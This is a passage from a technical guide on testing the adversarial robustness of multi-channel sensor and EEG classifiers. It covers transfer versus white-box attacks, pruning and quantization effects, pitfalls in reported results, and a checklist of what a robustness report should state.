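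In tests on six multi-channel datasets, ReLATE+ needed about 78% less computing time than testing all 14 designs. When an attack covered all of the data, the design it chose had an attack success rate that was on average 1.9 points higher than the best design's and 16.3 points lower than a random design's. The paper's headline result, that ReLATE+ comes within 2.02% of the best design, averages gaps in clean accuracy with gaps in attack success, so it doesn't measure robustness alone.

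Choosing the best design can't remove a weakness that all the candidates share, and many attacks still succeeded against the chosen design. When attacks covered all of the data, their success rate was 23.6% on recordings of people articulating words and 42.9% on the UWave gestures.

The detection step also struggles with small perturbations. Against four gradient attacks at ε = 0.1, its two frequency methods detected 82–84% and 90–93% of perturbed data on average. At ε = 0.01, these rates fell to 54–58% and 43–45%. ReLATE+ also ranks designs by their performance under attacks on all channels, without a separate proxy. The wristband's owner would have to repeat the ranking with attacks on only the channels the attacker can reach, because a design that resists attacks on all channels may depend heavily on the one channel left unprotected.

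Each device can also train its own secret networks after it leaves the factory, so that an attacker who steals the factory network has only a proxy. In *Moving Target Defense for Embedded Deep Visual Sensing against Adversarial Examples*, Song, Yan and Tan (2019) tested this on images. Between 7% and 17% of the perturbations computed on the original network still fooled a new one. Their system therefore runs several new networks, takes a majority vote and treats strong disagreement as a sign of attack.

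That transfer rate may understate the risk, because Song and colleagues used the Carlini-Wagner attack, which often transferred poorly in the sensor tests. FGSM or PGD with a larger perturbation budget could fool more of the new networks.

### Low transfer is not robustness

The main error in a transfer test is to take a low success rate from one weak proxy as evidence that the target is robust, because the next attacker may have a better proxy. The owner should test with several different proxies. Since they have access to the target, they should also run a white-box attack on the same channels as a harsher check.

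Rehman and Shafique (2026), in *AERIAL*, show how the two tests can disagree. They compressed networks that classify 22-channel brain signals, as a manufacturer might do to fit them on a small device. To measure transfer, they divided the accuracy lost under the transferred attack by the accuracy lost under a white-box PGD attack:

transfer efficiency = (A_clean − A_transfer) / (A_clean − A_direct).

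A transfer efficiency of 1 means that the transferred attack does as much damage as the white-box one. Half of the weights in EEGNet were pruned, and the network was trained further to recover its accuracy. Perturbations computed on the original network then had a transfer efficiency of 0.963 against the pruned version, and those computed on the pruned version had 0.928 against the original. For ShallowConvNet, the values were about 0.90 in both directions. Storing the weights and signals as 8-bit numbers instead of pruning gave values of at least 0.979.

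Pruning weakened transfer slightly but did not protect against the white-box attack. At ε = 0.005, that attack lowered the original EEGNet's accuracy from 57.4% to 22.8% and the pruned model's from 58.4% to 23.6%. With a transfer test alone, the pruned model would have wrongly appeared more robust.

Accuracy under attack can also mislead if a report leaves out clean accuracy. When Rehman and Shafique pruned 70% of EEGNet's weights, its accuracy under attack was 24.0%, higher than the unpruned model's. But its clean accuracy was only 26.0%, little better than guessing among four classes.

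A white-box test can also give misleading results. Chowdhury and Hossain (2026), in *Making Brain-Computer Interfaces More Secure*, report that one network was correct on 47.66% of clean inputs and on 99.44% under FGSM at ε = 0.1. They attribute their unusually strong results to the form of the input, consistent training and averaging over several networks. If the networks had trained on FGSM perturbations, they may instead have learned to predict the label from the perturbation, because FGSM uses the true label to compute it. When accuracy rises under attack, an evaluator should look for a fault in the test before calling the network robust. Transfer attacks could have helped to check this result, but Chowdhury and Hossain leave them to future work.

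The best set of sensors to secure may also differ between white-box and transferred attacks. If the model's weights could leak, for example because a buyer of the device could extract them, the owner should choose the set that leaves the lowest white-box success rate. If the weights are well protected and the two sets cost the same, the transfer rates from the best proxies are a better guide to the current risk.

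### What a report of the test must state

- The target's architecture, preprocessing and clean accuracy, and whether the tested version is the one that runs on the device. In Rehman and Shafique's tests, the simulated and deployed 8-bit versions gave the same label in 95–98% of cases.
- What the attacker has: which channels they can read, which they can change, what training data they hold and whether they can query the target.
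- Each proxy's architecture, training data and clean accuracy, how often it agrees with the target, and whether the two share windows, people or devices.
- The perturbation budget, with its norm, its value for each channel in physical units, and any other limits, such as one on the signal-to-noise ratio.
- The channel mask, how the evaluator chose it, whether it stays the same for every window, and what share of the readings it opens. Chowdhury and Hossain describe Feng and colleagues' attack on brain signals as changing 5% of the data, but it changed only 0.25% of the readings.
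- The attack method, step size, number of steps, random restarts and software. At CERN, PGD with the same settings gave a robust accuracy of 79.4% in one software package and 83.8% in another.
- Whether each perturbation still works, and still fits the budget, after the real preprocessing.
- Whether the attack was targeted, what counted as a success, and the raw counts behind every rate.
- The target's error rates on clean windows, under equally masked random noise, and under a white-box attack with the same mask.
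- The results for every proxy, mask and budget, including the average and the best proxy.
- The number of windows, people and training runs, and how much the results vary between them.
- Which channels the owner secured and how, which attackers can still change them, and the result of the repeat test with a fresh proxy.
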